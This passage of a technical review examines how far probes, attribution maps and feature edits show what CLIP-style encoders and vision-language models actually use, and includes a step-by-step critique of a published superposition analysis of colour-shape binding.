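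Agarwal and colleagues tested the importance maps by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with noise, about 0.5% of the image at a time, and tracking CLIP's accuracy. If a map ranks pixels well, accuracy falls early and the area under the curve is small. On ImageNet, CCI's area was 0.181, compared with 0.246 for the best earlier method. They also ran the reverse test, revealing pixels on a blank canvas from most to least important, where a larger area is better. CCI scored 0.418 against 0.384. For finding COCO images from captions, the area in the noise test fell from 0.267 to 0.106. The maps therefore identify regions that affect CLIP's output. As with erased features, though, the encoder doesn't normally receive photographs with patches of noise, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from the noise itself.

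### Does the background cause the errors?

Agarwal and colleagues used these maps to re-examine CounterAnimals, a benchmark that sorts animal photographs into an easy and a hard set, meant to differ in how typical the background is. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. To test whether CLIP was relying on the background, they drew the map for the class it had wrongly chosen in each error and checked whether the map overlapped more with the object or with the background. By this measure, the background drove only 6.2% of the errors in the easy set and 7.3% in the hard set. Many of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

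They then changed the backgrounds directly, using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in front of 20 backgrounds, such as a railway track and a living room. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points on the resulting 33,000 images. It hardly changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but fell by more than 50 points for slugs, alligator lizards and water ouzels (birds that live by streams). Yet using the maps, they classed only 15.6% of the errors on the new images as background-driven.

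These two results are easier to reconcile given that CLIP's choice depends on a margin between captions, whereas each map explains the score for one caption. Suppose a stream adds 2 to the margin of "water ouzel" over another small bird, and the bird's own appearance subtracts 0.5. CLIP picks "water ouzel" by 1.5 when the bird is beside the stream. In a living room, the 2 disappears and CLIP picks the other bird by 0.5. The map for that class highlights the bird, because the bird makes the picture resemble the caption. The error then counts as driven by the object, although only the background changed. The share of errors counted as background-driven can therefore greatly understate how much CLIP relies on backgrounds.

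A map of the difference between the right class's score and the chosen class's score would be a better measure. We could make it by blocking each group of patches and recording how much that difference changes.

In the supplement's comparison on the Waterbirds dataset, CCI assigned an average of 0.164 to the background for misclassified birds, against 0.042 for an earlier method. *Concept Regions Matter* presents the higher value as a better diagnosis of reliance on background. Without an independent measure of how much the background affected those classifications, the higher value could also be an overestimate, so the comparison doesn't establish how accurate the maps are.

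The model that edited the images may have changed more than the background. The 41 people the researchers surveyed gave the edits an average of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the main object, but people may not notice slight changes in texture or lighting that affect CLIP. A useful control, like the one in Lowe and colleagues' clustering tests, would be to give each object a newly generated background of its usual kind. Any fall in accuracy there would be due to the editing, much as a random removal shows the effect of editing features in itself.

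Accuracy alone doesn't identify the cause of the errors. Agarwal and colleagues also made the objects smaller in some images and changed the viewpoint in others. For the original CLIP ViT-B/16, accuracy on the new backgrounds fell from 52.2% to 25.0% with smaller objects and to 26.1% with new viewpoints. The share of background-driven errors rose to 33.9% with smaller objects but only to 16.8% with new viewpoints.

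### Matching a feature edit to an image edit

Editing the image tests the whole system, and we can see what we changed. But it often changes several properties at once, and it doesn't tell us which features caused the output to change. Editing the features targets a chosen direction, but that direction may not mean what we think, the edited features may not correspond to any image, and the test covers only the part of the system after the edit.

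For a CLIP-style score, we can check one against the other. Take the embeddings of the same photograph with and without a collar, and let $\delta$ be the difference between them. If $v$ is our estimate of the collar direction, we can split $\delta$ into a part along $v$ and a remainder $\delta_\perp$. The change in the margin between captions $t_1$ and $t_2$ is then

$$\frac{\delta \cdot (t_1 - t_2)}{\tau} = \frac{(v \cdot \delta)\,\big(v \cdot (t_1 - t_2)\big)}{\tau} + \frac{\delta_\perp \cdot (t_1 - t_2)}{\tau}$$

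If painting out the collar changes the margin by 1.2 and the first term is 1.0, most of the effect is through $v$. The other 0.2 comes from collar information that $v$ doesn't capture or from side effects of the painting. If the first term is close to zero, a probe may still use $v$ to separate photos with and without collars perfectly, but $v$ doesn't explain why this output changed.

The melanoma classifier is also linear, so the same split would show how much of the change in its score after reddening came from the two red components and how much came from elsewhere.

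## Whether the whole system uses what a probe can read

If a probe reads a property correctly from the features but the whole system gets it wrong, there is a gap between what is decodable and what the system uses. Interpreting this gap requires knowing what input each readout received and how well it would do without the right image. Dual encoders are the simpler case because their readout is a single dot product.

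### Which colour belongs to which object

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* tests whether CLIP can match an image to the right caption when both captions contain the same words. For an image of a red cube and a blue sphere, the captions would be "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". Choosing between them requires connecting each colour with its object, which researchers call binding. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, the right caption had the higher CLIP similarity score 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On two sets of rendered animals, the figures were 53% and 50%.

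The researchers then trained linear probes on each encoder's embeddings. Each probe predicted which of eight colours a particular shape had, such as the cube or the sphere. The test scenes contained combinations that didn't occur in the training scenes. Accuracy was 96% on image embeddings and 100% on text embeddings.

The 12.5% baseline from guessing among eight colours is too low, because an embedding that only listed the colours in a two-object scene would let a probe narrow the answer to two and be right half the time. As a control, the researchers trained encoders from random weights to recognise which attributes were present, but not which objects they belonged to. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Probes on CLIP's image embeddings score far above the image control. The text control is surprisingly high for embeddings that should contain no binding, perhaps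 because the text encoder still preserved some information about word order.

So binding is decodable from both embeddings but has almost no effect on the comparison between them. Let $t_+$ be the embedding of the right caption and $t_-$ that of the swapped one. CLIP chooses correctly when

$$x \cdot (t_+ - t_-) > 0$$

The text probes show that $t_+$ and $t_-$ differ, so a caption's embedding is not just a sum of word vectors, which would make every pair tie. However, the difference points in a direction that has little to do with how binding changes the image embedding. On CLEVR, the weights of the image and text probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.20.

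The researchers therefore multiplied the text embeddings by a matrix $A$, which changes the left side to $x \cdot A(t_+ - t_-)$. No matrix can help if the two captions have the same embedding, because $A$ times zero is zero, or if the two arrangements of colours give the same image embedding, because the same caption would then score higher for both pictures. The researchers kept both encoders frozen and trained $A$ on images with correct and swapped captions. On new CLEVR scenes, accuracy rose from 58% to 95%, and on the animals it reached 97% and 94%. The similarity between the probes' weights rose to 0.75. Accuracy on ordinary single-object classification fell slightly.

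This is strong evidence that both embeddings retain the information, but not that the original CLIP score uses it, since multiplying by $A$ creates a new readout.

The matrix also helped with photographs. Training $A$ on photographs with shuffled captions raised accuracy on a test of relations between objects from 63% to 82%. These results are harder to interpret, because a caption with swapped words often describes something unlikely. If $m$ is the average image embedding, every margin includes the term $m \cdot A(t_+ - t_-)$, which is the same for all images. Training can make this term favour likely captions whatever the picture shows.

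### Scoring captions with the wrong image

To control for this problem, Li and colleagues replace each image with another from the same benchmark, leave the captions and labels unchanged, and measure accuracy again. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the captions. They subtract the new accuracy from the original and call the difference the grounded gain.

One of their tests uses captions that swap who acts and who is acted on. CLIP scored 72.71% on it, and NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on shuffled captions, scored 85.14%. With unrelated images, CLIP scored 41.31% and NegCLIP 62.80%. Using the correct images therefore raised NegCLIP's score by 22.3 points, compared with 31.4 for CLIP. The matrix $A$ needs the same control on photographs because it was trained there on captions shuffled in the same way. The CLEVR result is safer because a blue cube is as likely as a red one,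 so the wording alone gives little clue to the right caption.

Li and colleagues chose a left-right test on which every readout they used to check the test scored close to 50% with unrelated images. CLIP's deployed score was at chance with both the correct images (49.64%) and unrelated ones (49.69%).

### Why distances can't distinguish left from right

Li and colleagues prove that some scoring rules must fail at this task, however good the encoder is. For example, a rule that depends only on which words occur gives "the dog is left of the cat" and "the cat is left of the dog" the same score.

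A more elaborate rule also compares relations between words with relations between patches. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the strength of the match between patch $i$ and word $j$, and let $K_{ii'}$ be a number describing how patches $i$ and $i'$ are related. The relation between the image regions for words $j$ and $k$ is then

$$M_{jk} = \sum_{i,i'} \pi_{ij}\,K_{ii'}\,\pi_{i'k}$$

If $B_{kj}$ describes the relation between the same two words in the caption, the score is

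$$F = \sum_{j,k} M_{jk}\,B_{kj}$$

Suppose $K$ is symmetric, as it is for distances and similarities between patches, so that $M_{jk} = M_{kj}$. Reversing the relation in the caption exchanges $B_{jk}$ and $B_{kj}$, which only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so $F$ stays the same. Further training of the encoder can change the matches $\pi$, but $F$ will still be equal for the two captions. The argument takes the matches as fixed. Li and colleagues extend it to captions that swap two nouns and keep the same grammatical structure.

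Suppose the dog is 0.2 of the way across the picture and the cat 0.7. The distance between them is 0.5 in either order. But the signed difference is $0.2 - 0.7 = -0.5$ for the dog minus the cat and $+0.5$ for the cat minus the dog, so it distinguishes the two captions.

The theorem doesn't cover CLIP's own score, because CLIP's text encoder processes the words in order. Li and colleagues found that the two captions received different embeddings and their scores never tied. Experiments, rather than the theorem, show that CLIP's score fails on left and right. The likely cause, much as with binding, is that the difference between the caption embeddings doesn't align with the difference between the image embeddings.

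### Reading positions from the patches

The readout that Li and colleagues built uses the signed difference. It embeds each content word separately and compares it with every patch of the frozen encoder. Each patch then has the same total weight to distribute among the words, and each word receives the same total. The readout keeps only the weight above an even spread and calculates the average position $c$ of what remains for each word. For a caption with subject $s$ and object $o$, the score is

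$$D = e \cdot (c_s - c_o)$$

where $e$ is an arrow pointing left for "left of" and right for "right of". A positive $D$ means that the picture agrees with the caption.

The table shows accuracy on the left-right test. The half-crop method encodes regions of the image separately and compares them. For the language models, "likelihood" means choosing the more probable answer, and "chat" means letting the model write its own answer.

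| Readout | Right image | Unrelated image | Grounded gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, deployed score | 49.64% | 49.69% | -0.1 |
| CLIP, half-crop | 83.67% | 49.16% | +34.5 |
| CLIP, signed difference | 90.45% | 49.03% | +41.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, likelihood | 65.80% | 49.44% | +16.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, chat | 65.74% | 50.10% | +15.6 |
| Qwen3.6, likelihood | 74.76% | 49.29% | +25.5 |
| Qwen3.6, chat | 89.74% | 49.07% | +40.7 |

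The 90.45% shows that the patch features retain enough information to recover the direction, but not that CLIP has a concept of "left", because Li and colleagues supply the rule for what "left" means and the position of each patch in the grid. The features only have to indicate which patches contain the dog and which contain the cat. A readout built for this purpose is evidence that the direction can be decoded, but not that a model uses it. LLaVA-1.5 also receives patch features from a CLIP encoder, and its 65.80% suggests that it only partly uses them to determine direction.

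A failed readout is also weak evidence. On What'sUp-A, a test with four captions per image, the signed difference was right 31.62% of the time with CLIP, compared with 25% for guessing. A variant that locates each word independently reached 41.18%, and the original method reached 74.26% with SigLIP 2. Li and colleagues found fewer errors in locating the objects with SigLIP 2, so at least some of CLIP's low score comes from mislocating objects.

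### Backgrounds in zero-shot classification

The score can also depend on a property it should ignore. In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) tested CLIP on Waterbirds with the captions "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird". When they erased the backgrounds, accuracy rose for birds on atypical backgrounds and fell for waterbirds on water. This is evidence that the score used the background. Erasing a background also makes a photo look unnatural, but that alone is unlikely to raise accuracy for exactly the birds whose backgrounds had been misleading.

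The captions seem to contribute to the problem. Dai and Joshi found that "a photo of a camel" was relatively similar to desert photos without camels, and "a photo of a cow" to pastures without cows. The difference between two such caption embeddings would then partly reflect the difference between the animals' usual settings.

A trained probe can use another direction. Dai and Joshi fitted linear classifiers to CLIP's features for 29 attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Each attribute is unevenly distributed between men and women, so they gave more weight in training to under-represented groups, such as men with blond hair. For more than 25 attributes, accuracy exceeded 75% even in the group where the classifier did worst. The features therefore support classifiers that depend much less on gender. The zero-shot test used birds and the probes used portraits, so comparing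 the results doesn't measure the gap between the two methods on the same task.

The group labels matter here because an ordinary probe can also rely on the background. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on an encoder trained with CLIP's loss, using photos of nine kinds of object. Accuracy was 95.98% on the original photos, 89.41% when they pasted the object onto another background from its own class, and 77.31% when they pasted it onto a random background. The pasting itself may explain part of the first drop, so the second drop, of 12.1 points, better measures how much the probe relied on the background.

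### Equal probes and unequal language models

McLaughlin and colleagues used silhouette scores to try to infer whether medical errors began in the encoder or in the language model. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) took a more direct approach and compared the models' answers with readouts of their own encoders. According to Zhang's summary in *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), the direct readouts outperformed the complete vision-language models on tasks that depend mainly on vision. Fu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was how the language model used the visual information. This is a gap between what can be decoded from the encoder and what the whole system uses, although a direct readout also doesn't have to interpret a question or put the answer into words.

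Kuhn and colleagues show why a probe's score on an encoder's pooled vector poorly predicts how well a language model will do with the encoder's patch vectors. They trained three encoders of the same size on the same data, one with CLIP's loss, one with SigLIP's, and one with their own method, LeVLJEPA, which predicts each embedding from the one it is paired with instead of comparing it with wrong captions. They then froze each encoder and a small language model, and trained only a network connecting the two. VQAv2 is a benchmark of general questions about photos.

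| Encoder | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNet, linear probe | VQAv2 with Llama-1B | VQAv2 with Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's loss | 47.32% | 65.75% | 51.6% | 49.4% |
| SigLIP's loss | 50.78% | 66.34% | 49.2% | 47.7% |
| LeVLJEPA | 42.45% | 65.42% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| Random weights | – | – | 43.2% | 43.6% |

Probe scores differ by less than one point across the three encoders, while question-answering scores differ by 5.0 points with one language model and 6.4 with the other. Those differences are large, because an encoder with random weights already allows about 43% and training the encoder added only 4 to 11 points. The encoders' zero-shot ranking is the reverse of their VQAv2 ranking. Three encoders are too few to establish a general inverse relationship, but the results show that neither the probe score nor the zero-shot score, both computed on the pooled vector, measures what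 a language model can get from the patches.

### Counting the legs of an edited ostrich

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, looked for gaps inside the language model. They used pairs of pictures, such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 normal pictures, but in only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 pictures, it gave the same answer after the edit.

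For each layer, the researchers trained a small nonlinear probe to predict the count from the state at the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the familiar count for an edited picture, a probe at some intermediate layer gave the correct count more than 50% probability before the familiar count became more probable at later layers. The figure was 62.5% for the 7B version of the model. The researchers included only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on new examples, but searching many layers still makes it more likely that a probe error will be counted as a success. In roughly half of the failures, the correct count was probably decodable but didn't determine the answer.

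To test whether the 3B model uses what a probe can read, Zhou and colleagues ran it on the normal picture, replaced the last token's state at one layer with the state from the edited picture, and let the remaining layers run. They measured the shift towards the edited count as the change in that count's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) minus the change in the familiar count's logit. The average shift was small up to layer 26, rose from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27, and ended at 0.301. Nearly all of the rise in layer 27 came from attention, the step in which a token takes in information from other positions.

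A swap at the last layer reproduces the output for the edited picture, so 0.301 is the average effect of editing the picture itself. That effect multiplies the odds of the edited count over the familiar one by only about 1.35, which helps explain why the answer so rarely changed.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that late states affect the answer and earlier ones don't. They swap the state only at the last token, so after an early swap, attention can still bring in information from the patches of the normal picture. The weak early effect therefore shows that the early count at the last token has little influence on the answer, but not how much the model depends on early states at the image positions.

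The researchers also blurred images from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until outlines were unrecognisable. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of these were correct. They interpret this as the benchmark giving credit for answers that don't depend on visual detail. But if a model answers "no" whenever it can't make out the object, its correct answers about absent objects will stay the same however blurred the image is, even if it used visual detail when the image was sharp.

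### Removing what the probe reads

Zhang probed and intervened on the same states. In each question, the model sees two pictures, the first with a marked reference and the second with four candidates, and must pick the candidate that matches the reference. On random squiggles, where the right candidate is an exact copy, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of questions correctly. A linear probe on the state just before the answer reached 64%. A readout given the location of each shape reached 100%, but this is easy when the matching shapes have identical pixels.

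Zhang then edited the three-dimensional subspace that the probe reads. Removing it, or making it two or four times as strong, changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, no more than equally large edits to random subspaces. To check whether the layer responds to edits at all, Zhang added the direction of a different answer letter at the same place. This switched 2.8 to 3.8% of the answers, against at most 0.4% for random directions, so the layer does respond, though only weakly. The result is good evidence that the model's answer doesn't depend on the subspace that the probe reads, even though the match can be decoded from it. As with the erasure methods, other copies of the information may remain.

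When the task was to match corresponding points in photographs of different objects of the same kind, the model answered 43.8% correctly. A probe at the final position, just before the answer, scored 43.3%, but a readout of the image positions scored 16.3 points higher than that probe. A researcher who probed only the final position would have concluded that the information was missing, when it was present in the image positions but hadn't reached the answer.

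Zhang traced the comparison between the two pictures to small sets of attention heads, units that control which positions exchange information. The models use these heads, since redistributing their attention lowered accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points on squiggles and on matching points in two views of the same scene, compared with at most 7 for control heads. Training only these heads, which make up 0.02% of the parameters, raised accuracy on the photographs by 25 to 28 percentage points.

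### When the answer depends on the form of the question

Qwen3.6 scored 15 points higher on the left-right test when it wrote an answer than when Li and colleagues compared the likelihoods of the options. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, an informal post on LLaVA-1.5-7B, gives a more extreme example. When asked "Is there a lamp in this image?", the model answered yes for every picture, including all 39 without a lamp.

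The post applies Anthropic's J-lens to the states at the image positions. This method scores words by how much a state tends to raise their chance of appearing in the output. Words for objects in the picture had a median rank of 16 out of 32,000. The absent lamp ranked 111th, and absent objects that the question didn't mention ranked 430th. When the question instead offered a choice, such as "a lamp or a dog", the model answered correctly 77 times out of 78, counting "Dalmatian" as a dog.

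The difference between present and absent objects could be decoded, and the model could use visual evidence to choose between two objects, but it did not use that evidence when answering yes-or-no questions. A claim about what a model uses therefore has to specify the question as well as the model. The evidence is limited to one older model and 39 pictures, although an ordinary logit lens, which applies the model's final word-predicting layer to an earlier state, gave the same separation between present and absent objects.

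### Language models that make up for weak features

A vision-language model can overcome a weakness in its encoder's features. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, using parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. A patch that shows only fur is hard to identify without the patches around it. The researchers blocked attention between a part's patches and the rest of the image in models that use a CLIP encoder, such as LLaVA-1.5.

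They applied the logit lens to these patches in the language model and scored the rank of the right word, such as "ear", among all $V$ words in the vocabulary:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log V}$$

With 32,000 words, first place scores 1 and eighth place about 0.8. Without any blocking, the models averaged about 0.8 or higher.

Blocking attention only in the language model lowered the scores slightly, so CLIP's features normally contain most of the necessary context. Blocking it in both networks lowered them sharply. With attention blocked only in CLIP, the scores recovered most of the way to normal in the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5, and less fully in the smaller models. The language model could evidently rebuild much of the missing context from the other patches.

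Takishita and colleagues measured what could be decoded inside the language model, but didn't test whether the models' answers about ears and tails also recovered. Their result still weakens any inference from poor CLIP features to a poor system. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' colour study, a probe inside mPLUG-Owl's language model recovered object classes that a probe on its retrained encoder had mostly missed.

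### Swapping concepts inside the model

The post on LLaVA also describes edits to the model's internal states. The J-lens gives a direction for each word, so the author could swap the amounts of "dog" and "cat" in the states for the prompt and the picture. Before the swap, the model described one picture as a Dalmatian on a grassy field. Afterward, it described the same picture as a "cat with black and white spots standing on grass". An equally strong swap of two words unrelated to the picture had no effect.

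Changing the features changed the answer, which is evidence that the model uses them. But the edit wasn't perfectly targeted, since replacing "car" with "plane" also added a sky that wasn't in the photo. An exact exchange left the model about evenly balanced between the two words, and a full switch took an edit 1.25 to 1.5 times as strong. The edited states may therefore lie outside the range that real pictures produce.

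Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, tested whether such a change carries over to a further step of reasoning. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a national flag and asked for either the country or its capital. For each country they chose a set of word directions, and let $P$ be the projection onto the directions for both countries together. If $h_{\text{Can}}$ is the model's state for the Canadian flag and $h_{\text{Aus}}$ its state for the Australian flag with the same question, the edited state is

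$$h' = (I - P)\,h_{\text{Can}} + P\,h_{\text{Aus}}$$

The first term keeps everything outside the chosen directions, and the second inserts the Australian part.

When the question was about the country, this edit redirected nearly every answer, even with a single direction per country. For the capital, the choice of directions mattered more. Exchanging only the amounts of "Canada" and "Australia" left the answer at "Ottawa", while replacing the components along 25 directions per country changed it to "Canberra". Across pairs of flags, as few as five directions per country redirected nearly every capital when Huang and Wang chose them to reconstruct what distinguished one country's states from other countries' states. Using the directions for about eight spellings and translations of the country's name redirected fewer than half.

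The single-name edit for Canada left too much of "Canada" in place, so a researcher who tried only that edit might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the country to find the capital.

The successful edits may have inserted the capital directly instead of changing the country from which the model derives it. The inserted part comes from a run in which the model was already computing "Canberra", and Huang and Wang edited every layer of the language model, including late layers, where that run may contain the capital itself. They excluded the words for capitals when choosing the directions, but related words can point in similar directions and carry some of the answer. Editing only the layers before the capital becomes readable would help separate the two explanations.

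## A published cluster argument checked step by step

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025), a workshop paper from the computer vision conference ICCV, proposes an explanation for CLIP's trouble matching colours to objects, starting from a cluster plot. It argues that CLIP's image encoder uses the same units for several concepts, and that this sharing leads it to attach attributes to the wrong objects.

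### From a plot to a cause

The researchers ran photos from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles, through CLIP ViT-L/14 and plotted the outputs with t-SNE. Most classes formed separate clusters. Dogs, cats, horses and deer overlapped somewhat, which the researchers took as a hint that related concepts share dimensions.

Next, they used simpler pictures to look for sharing in individual units, and found units that were most active for several shapes or colours. Finally, they compared pairs of properties, such as "red" and "square". Pairs with a higher sharing score tended to have closer average embeddings, and a simple classifier made more mistakes on them. They concluded that sharing is a "key bottleneck" for binding.

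Their term for this sharing is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses it for networks that represent more properties than they have dimensions, so that the directions for different properties must overlap. Suppose one number $h$ has to carry two properties, present in amounts $f_1$ and $f_2$ that are usually zero and never negative. The network can store

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

and a readout can recover $f_1$ as $\max(h, 0)$ and $f_2$ as $\max(-h, 0)$. This fails only when both properties are present at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that as the properties become rarer, such a readout recovers both almost perfectly, while a linear readout always leaves at least half of each property's variance unexplained. They count properties as being in superposition only if their directions overlap and a readout of a stated kind can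 recover each one to a stated accuracy.

### What overlapping clusters can show

A t-SNE plot can look the same for strong and weak clusters, so the CIFAR-10 plot doesn't establish how far apart the classes are. The overlap between dogs and cats is also weak evidence of superposition. Suppose a dog embedding is 0.9 times a "furry animal" direction plus 0.44 times a "dog" direction, and a cat embedding is the same but with a "cat" direction in place of the "dog" direction. If the three directions are perpendicular, the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.81. They are close because dogs and cats share a property, even though each of the three properties has its own dimension.

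Aravindan and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to see which parts of a picture affect its similarity score with a caption. Grad-CAM weights a layer's activations by their influence on that score. In a picture with a red square and a green circle, the map for "a green square" highlighted both objects, which they call a binding failure. But each object matches one word of the caption, so each could raise the score even in a model that binds colours to shapes correctly. The test of binding is whether a real green square would raise the score more, which a single map can't show.

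### Are the units neurons?

For the unit analysis, the researchers made 500 pictures, each with one to five objects. Every object had one of five shapes, one of six colours and one of five positions, for a total of sixteen possible properties. The researchers recorded 24,576 units in the encoder's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the two-layer networks that each of its 24 transformer blocks applies to every token separately.

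Aravindan and colleagues describe each MLP as having two layers of 1,024 neurons, but the model's configuration file on Hugging Face lists 4,096 hidden neurons in the first layer and 1,024 outputs in the second. The encoder therefore has $24 \times 4{,}096 = 98{,}304$ hidden neurons, and the 24,576 units are the $24 \times 1{,}024$ outputs. They do call these units "MLP output neurons" on their poster. OpenAI's code for CLIP, reproduced in the documentation of the Backprop library, shows that each block adds these outputs to the vector it passes to the next block.

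This matters because a hidden neuron has its own nonlinearity, which gives the network a reason to use that neuron for something in particular. The vector passed between blocks has no such nonlinearity, so properties needn't line up with its individual entries. Take two properties stored along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes:

$$x_1 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad x_2 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

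Both entries respond to both properties, but $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ recovers $f_1$ exactly. With two properties in two dimensions, there is no superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) says to expect mixed responses like these from the entries of this vector, even without superposition. The entries aren't completely interchangeable in CLIP, since Crabbé and colleagues found a few far larger than the rest, but a mixed response in a single entry is still poor evidence of sharing.

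There is better evidence for hidden neurons. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured how each hidden neuron affects CLIP's output through the later attention layers, and found that a single direction describes each neuron's effect well. When they rebuilt these directions from the embeddings of words, one neuron's direction included both "yacht" and "cabriolet". So some CLIP neurons contribute to several concepts, but this result doesn't connect them to binding failures.

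### What the entropy ranking selects

Aravindan and colleagues ranked the 500 pictures by each unit's activation and counted how often each property occurred in the top 30. If $o_f$ is the count for property $f$, the unit's affinity for that property and its entropy are

$$a_f = \frac{o_f}{\sum_{g} o_g} \qquad\qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_f a_f \log a_f$$

A low entropy means a few properties account for most of the counts. To find selective units, the researchers took those with the lowest entropy. For example, unit 563 in block 16 responded mainly to circles, squares and the colour pink, and unit 466 in block 18 responded mainly to pink and black shapes.

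They report that the top pictures for low-entropy units mostly show a single object. Each such picture adds one shape, one colour and one position to the counts, so the affinities for shapes add up to 1/3, as do those for colours and positions. No single property can have an affinity above 1/3. Here is the entropy, with natural logarithms, of some idealised units:

| The unit responds to | Entropy |
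|---|---|
| Any object equally | 2.77 |
| Squares and circles, of any colour and in any position | 2.46 |
| Squares, of any colour and in any position | 2.23 |
| Red squares, in any position | 1.64 |
| Red squares in the centre | 1.10 |

The unit for red squares in the centre ranks first. If it is active only when all three properties occur together, it represents their combination, which is what binding requires. But its affinities for "red", "square" and "centre" would all be high, so it might look like a unit that mixes unrelated concepts. A list of preferred properties doesn't distinguish it from a unit that responds to anything red and to anything square, which would be a more likely cause of confusion.

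Unit 563 may also respond to a property that isn't on the list, such as coloured area. A square or a circle covers more of the picture than a triangle of the same width, so a unit that tracks coloured area could prefer squares and circles. The researchers checked this unit's activation across the patches of several pictures and found it was strong for its preferred shapes and weak for a lone triangle. That result is consistent with a response to the two shapes or to area.

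Chance also lowers the entropy of the top-ranked units. Thirty random pictures will rarely contain equal numbers of every colour, and ranking 24,576 units by entropy picks out those with the most uneven counts. Repeating the ranking with shuffled activations would show how low the entropy gets by chance, but Aravindan and colleagues report no such baseline.

### A sharing score that ignores who shares

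To compare pairs of properties, they took the 1,000 units with the lowest entropy and defined

$$S(f_1, f_2) = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{a^{(i)}_{f_1} + a^{(i)}_{f_2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{16} a^{(i)}_{f_j}}$$

where $a^{(i)}_f$ is unit $i$'s affinity for property $f$. By definition, a unit's sixteen affinities add up to 1, so the denominator is always 1. If $A_f$ is the total affinity for property $f$ over all 1,000 units, then

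$$S(f_1, f_2) = A_{f_1} + A_{f_2}$$

The score adds up how much the units respond to each property separately. It contains no information about whether the same units respond to both. Compare two ways of serving "red" and "square" with two units, where an affinity of 0.06 for red or 0.07 for square means no preference:

| Arrangement | Unit 1: red, square | Unit 2: red, square | $S$ | Sum of products |
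|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit serves both | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Each unit serves one | 0.33, 0.07 | 0.06, 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

$S$ is the same in both rows. Multiplying the two affinities within each unit before adding them up does distinguish the rows, because a product is large only when one unit has a high affinity for both properties. (Even this would need a correction for properties that many units respond to.)

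Sixteen properties form 120 pairs, but the pairs' scores depend on just sixteen totals. If "circle" has a high total, all fifteen pairs that include it score higher. A scatter plot of all the pairs therefore seems to contain more independent evidence than it does.

### Averages of crowded pictures

The researchers compared $S$ with two measures of the image embeddings. $D$ is the straight-line distance between the average embeddings, or centroids, of the two properties. $M$ is the share of embeddings whose nearest centroid belongs to the wrong property. As $S$ increased, $D$ tended to fall and $M$ tended to rise.

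Every picture has at least three properties (a shape, a colour and a position), and a picture with five objects can have many more. If the number of objects, the shapes and the colours are all drawn evenly at random, about 200 of the 500 pictures contain something red, and more than half of those also contain a square. If each centroid averages all pictures with its property, a picture with both would contribute to the red centroid and the square centroid. Aravindan and colleagues also don't give a rule for deciding which centroid is "wrong" for such a picture.

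Other objects in a picture also shrink the distances between centroids. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene is roughly a sum of one vector per object. On computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, such sums explained 78% of the variation, or 83% with separate vectors for an object's place in the scene. If we treat the embedding of a picture with $n$ objects as the average of their vectors, the other objects contribute about equally to every centroid. The distance between the "red" and "blue" centroids is then about $1/n$ of what it would be for single objects.

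Some of the relationship between $S$ and $D$ could even come from the way the dataset is built. If the researchers counted properties once per object, the affinities for the six colours always add up to 1/3 for each unit, as do those for the five shapes. This fixes the average $S$ for each kind of pair, whatever the units respond to. The last column again assumes even random draws:

| Kind of pair | Average $S$ | Of pictures with either property, share with both |
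|---|---|---|
| Two colours | 111 | 23% |
| A colour and a shape | 122 | 32% |
| Two shapes | 133 | 28% |

Colour pairs have the lowest average $S$. They also share the fewest pictures, which tends to keep their centroids further apart. Plotting all kinds of pair together could therefore produce a slight negative correlation even without any shared units. Computing the correlation separately for each kind of pair would remove this effect.

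The error rate $M$ also doesn't measure binding. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same shapes and colours as one of a blue square and a red circle, so both contribute to the same shape and colour centroids. An encoder could place every picture near a correct centroid and still be unable to tell these two apart. Uselis and colleagues define concept recognition as scoring the properties in a scene above absent ones, and object recognition as scoring the combinations in a scene above absent ones. $M$ is closer to a measure of concept recognition, so it can miss binding failures, which are failures of object recognition.

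### The conclusion and its caveats

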